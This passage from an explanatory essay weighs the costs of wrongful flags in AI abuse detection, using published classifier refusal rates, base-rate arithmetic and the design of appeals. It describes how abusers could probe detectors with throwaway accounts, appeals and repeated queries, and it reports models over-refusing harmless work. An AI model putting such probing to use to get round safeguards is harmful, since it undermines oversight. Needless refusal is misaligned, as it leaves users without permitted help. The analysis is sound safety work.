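Slow reviews also reduce the value of an appeal stage, even if every decision is right, because S, the loss that a successful appeal avoids, shrinks as the user waits. A user who gets an account back the next day saves most of the $500, but one who waits three months may already have lost the client.

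### When removal on request is enough

Self-service removal, which many blocklists offer, skips the review. Everyone who asks gets back in, so k is close to zero, but reviewers no longer stop any abusers. Suppose all 18,990 banned users in the first example remove their own bans. The innocent ones save about $5 million, and self-service removal breaks even if each of the 9,000 abusers does about $555 of harm before the detector catches them again.

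That harm equals the harm per day multiplied by the days until redetection. An abuser who does $50 of harm a day would need 11 days to reach the limit. Removal on request suits spam very well because a spammer who sends mail to a spam trap may be back on the list within hours, after annoying some recipients.

This approach works less well for card fraud, since a company may learn that a card was stolen only when its owner reads the statement. An abuser who does $50 of harm a day does $1,500 in a month, almost three times the limit.

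Removing a flag on request is unsuitable when the suspected abuse is seeking help with a biological weapon. One reply may cause all the harm, and banning the user again would not take it back. The company may never detect the misuse, because it has no equivalent of a spam trap for what someone does in a laboratory. Removal on request would also let a patient attacker keep trying until one request succeeded.

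### What companies have published about errors

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, its *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reported that they raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was not statistically significant, so the true effect may have been smaller.

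*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow test of the successor, in which the classifier scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background, starting on 1 December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. The new system's 0.05% refusal rate covers all flagged queries, including any that deserved it, so the rate of wrongful flags should be somewhat lower. The size of the drop is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the older design, as they tested it, refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system's rate is only about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. Most of the apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from different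 cut-offs or traffic rather than the new design.

Other published figures use different units, which makes them easy to misread.

| System | Counted per | Share flagged | Includes correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers' successor | Request | 0.05% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5's safeguards at launch | Session | Under 5% | Yes |
| Anthropic's two-stage check on AI agents | Action | 0.4% | No |

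The Fable 5 figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement. It is hard to compare with the figure above it, which looks a hundred times better, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable 5 safeguards cover hacking and other subjects as well as weapons. The figure for agents comes from Anthropic data quoted on the blog mbgsec (2026).

Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop came from a decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifier had correctly flagged these requests under the old rule, so allowing them helps users but does not make the classifier more accurate.

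The way a company identifies harmless work can also distort its estimate of wrongful blocks. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocked defensive coding, Anthropic had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked much less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. If the grading model mistook some defensive sessions for attacks, as a classifier might, the test would have left out the sessions most likely to be wrongly blocked.

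A similar problem arises when a system sends uncertain cases to a person. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence against hidden instructions that try to hijack an AI agent. The researchers counted the decisions from one run in two ways. The first gave a false positive rate of 11.70% and a catch rate of 94.77% for attacks, while the second gave 1.51% and 0.80%. The system sent 68.5% of the test traffic to a reviewer, which readers could not tell from either pair of figures.

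### Averages and specialists

A low average error rate can hide a high rate in one field. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the harmless sequences, but it also refused none of the toxins. The test measured model refusals, not account bans, but an average over all users' traffic would tell a biologist who relied on Sonnet 5 little about the errors they would face.

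Tests can miss wrongful flags if they use the wrong kind of harmless request. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A low rate of false blocks on one standard set of harmless requests did not predict a low rate on legitimate requests about the same topics as the harmful ones. At most settings, the main probes blocked the majority of these legitimate requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

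Models with similar test scores can also perform very differently at a given cut-off. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared models that review conversations, with each set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The paper's own model caught 78.6% of harmful requests at that limit and DeepSeek caught 46.6%, although the two were almost equal on F1, a common summary of accuracy. Even the better result would be unusable as a basis for bans, because if one request in a thousand were harmful, a million requests would produce 786 correct flags and up to 49,950 wrong ones.

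None of these figures gives the share of innocent people whom a company wrongly penalises. To estimate that from a rate per request, suppose a user sends 1,000 harmless requests a year and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a flag. The chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 39%

A rate that sounds negligible could therefore affect four in ten users over a year. If a penalty required three flags instead of one, the chance would fall to about 1.4%, which is still roughly 140,000 people in a service with 10 million such users.

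Real errors are not independent. Someone who writes poetry may never see a flag, while a toxicologist may see several a day for the same kind of question. Wrongful flags therefore affect fewer people than the calculation suggests, but affect them much more often. Requiring several flags protects the poet from an occasional glitch and does almost nothing for the toxicologist. OpenAI's practice of limiting access once suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes a threshold has this weakness. A busy security tester can reach the threshold through honest work, as OpenAI acknowledges.

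### Costs that the formula misses

An average value of C doesn't show how unevenly the losses fall. One user may lose ten minutes to a wrongful ban, while another loses years of saved work and their main client. The company also bears little of this loss. If it counts only the $20 a month it loses in subscription fees, it will set C too low and ban too readily. It may also set H too low, since the victims of fraud or hacking are mostly strangers. It is hard to say which error is larger, but a company that weighs its own gains and losses has no particular reason to choose the right threshold for everyone else.

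A researcher who fears being flagged and losing an account may not ask a question about a pathogen, or may abandon a project. False positive rates don't count this lost research. They can even look better because of it, since cautious users stop sending the borderline requests that the classifier gets wrong.

Other users leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Some switch to open-weight models on their own computers, where the provider cannot detect abuse either.

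### Appeals as a way to test the detector

Abusers can use an appeal process to learn how to avoid the next ban. Someone with fifty throwaway accounts could give each one a different cover story, appeal every ban and see which story works. Abusers could also send so many appeals that innocent users wait longer, which reduces S even if reviewers reject every false claim.

How much an appeal helps an abuser depends on what else the abuser can observe. When a company blocks a reply, the user sees the result at once and can try another wording. An automated attacker in Anthropic's tests may call the model up to 400 times and learns which attempts were blocked. A written appeal that takes days reveals information more slowly, so refusing to hear appeals over blocked replies would protect little. An appeal over a banned account could reveal more, since the ban may rest on signals the user cannot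 test as easily, such as payment details.

Companies can make it more expensive for attackers to test their classifiers, but innocent users may pay too. Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. It limits these charges to biology, frontier language-model development and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic said that, as of September 2026, these categories had its lowest false positive rates. That limits the unfairness, but a biologist whom the classifier wrongly blocks still pays without getting an answer.

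Hiding the safeguards altogether creates a harder trade-off. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic said it initially hid Fable 5's restrictions on AI development because invisible safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives. Visible ones are easier to get around, so the classifier has to cover more requests. But Anthropic called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". This seems right, because a researcher can work around a block they know about but may publish wrong results if a model secretly gives worse answers. Wrongful flags that users can see and challenge may therefore do less damage than a smaller number of hidden ones.

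### Language models as the first reviewers

Much automated review already happens before users see a penalty. In the successor to Constitutional Classifiers, a probe that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the requests it received, without anyone having to file an appeal.

A second review can also clear actions that should have been stopped. mbgsec quotes Anthropic figures showing that adding a second stage to the check on AI agents cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If the system checked 10 million actions, of which 0.1% were bad, the second stage would spare about 809,000 harmless actions and miss 1,040 more bad ones. It is worthwhile unless missing one bad action does more than about 780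 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. The estimate of misses is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases.

Language models could also sort the appeals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a model asks the user for context, summarises the evidence and drafts an explanation, while people decide the difficult cases. In the earlier example with 184,500 appeals, suppose a model filters out 90% of the abusers' appeals and 10% of the innocent users'. People then have 22,050 appeals to read, at a cost of about $220,000 instead of $1.85 million. Innocent users still save about $1.6 million, which is now far more than the reviews cost, but 450 of them have their appeals rejected without a person reading them.

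That number assumes the model judges innocent appellants about as accurately as it judges anyone else. But they are an unusual group, because a classifier has already wrongly flagged every one of them. If the reviewing model makes similar mistakes, it might filter out 60% of them, or 2,700 people. Its error rate on ordinary traffic would not reveal this.

Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from two conventional classifiers were more strongly correlated than scores from a probe and a conventional classifier, and that combining a probe with a conventional classifier worked better than combining two conventional ones. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about innocent users, but it suggests that a reviewer should differ from the system it reviews.

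General-purpose models have known biases as judges. Kath and colleagues report that models trained with human feedback to be cautious tend to flag harmless text as abuse, including discussions of medicine or historical violence. The same model may change its verdict when someone rewords its instructions. Apologetic phrases can also make a model rate a text as safer. This is awkward for a system that reads appeals, because an abuser can easily add an apology and an innocent user may see nothing to apologise for.

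One way to limit the damage from errors is to let a model change a user's restrictions only when its confidence is very high. *SIRF* (2026) describes a deployed model that rechecks users flagged by a simpler system. It releases those it classifies as clearly innocent, imposes stricter treatment on those it classifies as clearly abusive, and leaves the original restriction on everyone else. The stricter treatment covers about 10% of flagged cases, and the releases amount to about 20% of the simpler system's false positives. Most wrongly flagged users therefore remain restricted, and some could face stricter treatment if the model misclassifies them as clearly abusive.

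A company could let the model grant appeals of minor penalties but leave rejections to a person. It could also have people reread a random sample of the appeals the model filtered out, to estimate how many innocent users it missed. For grave risks, the model should not restore access alone, since one persuasive lie could lead to serious harm. In any of these roles, the model will probably be more useful if it can check the client's contract or the login records instead of only rereading the conversation.
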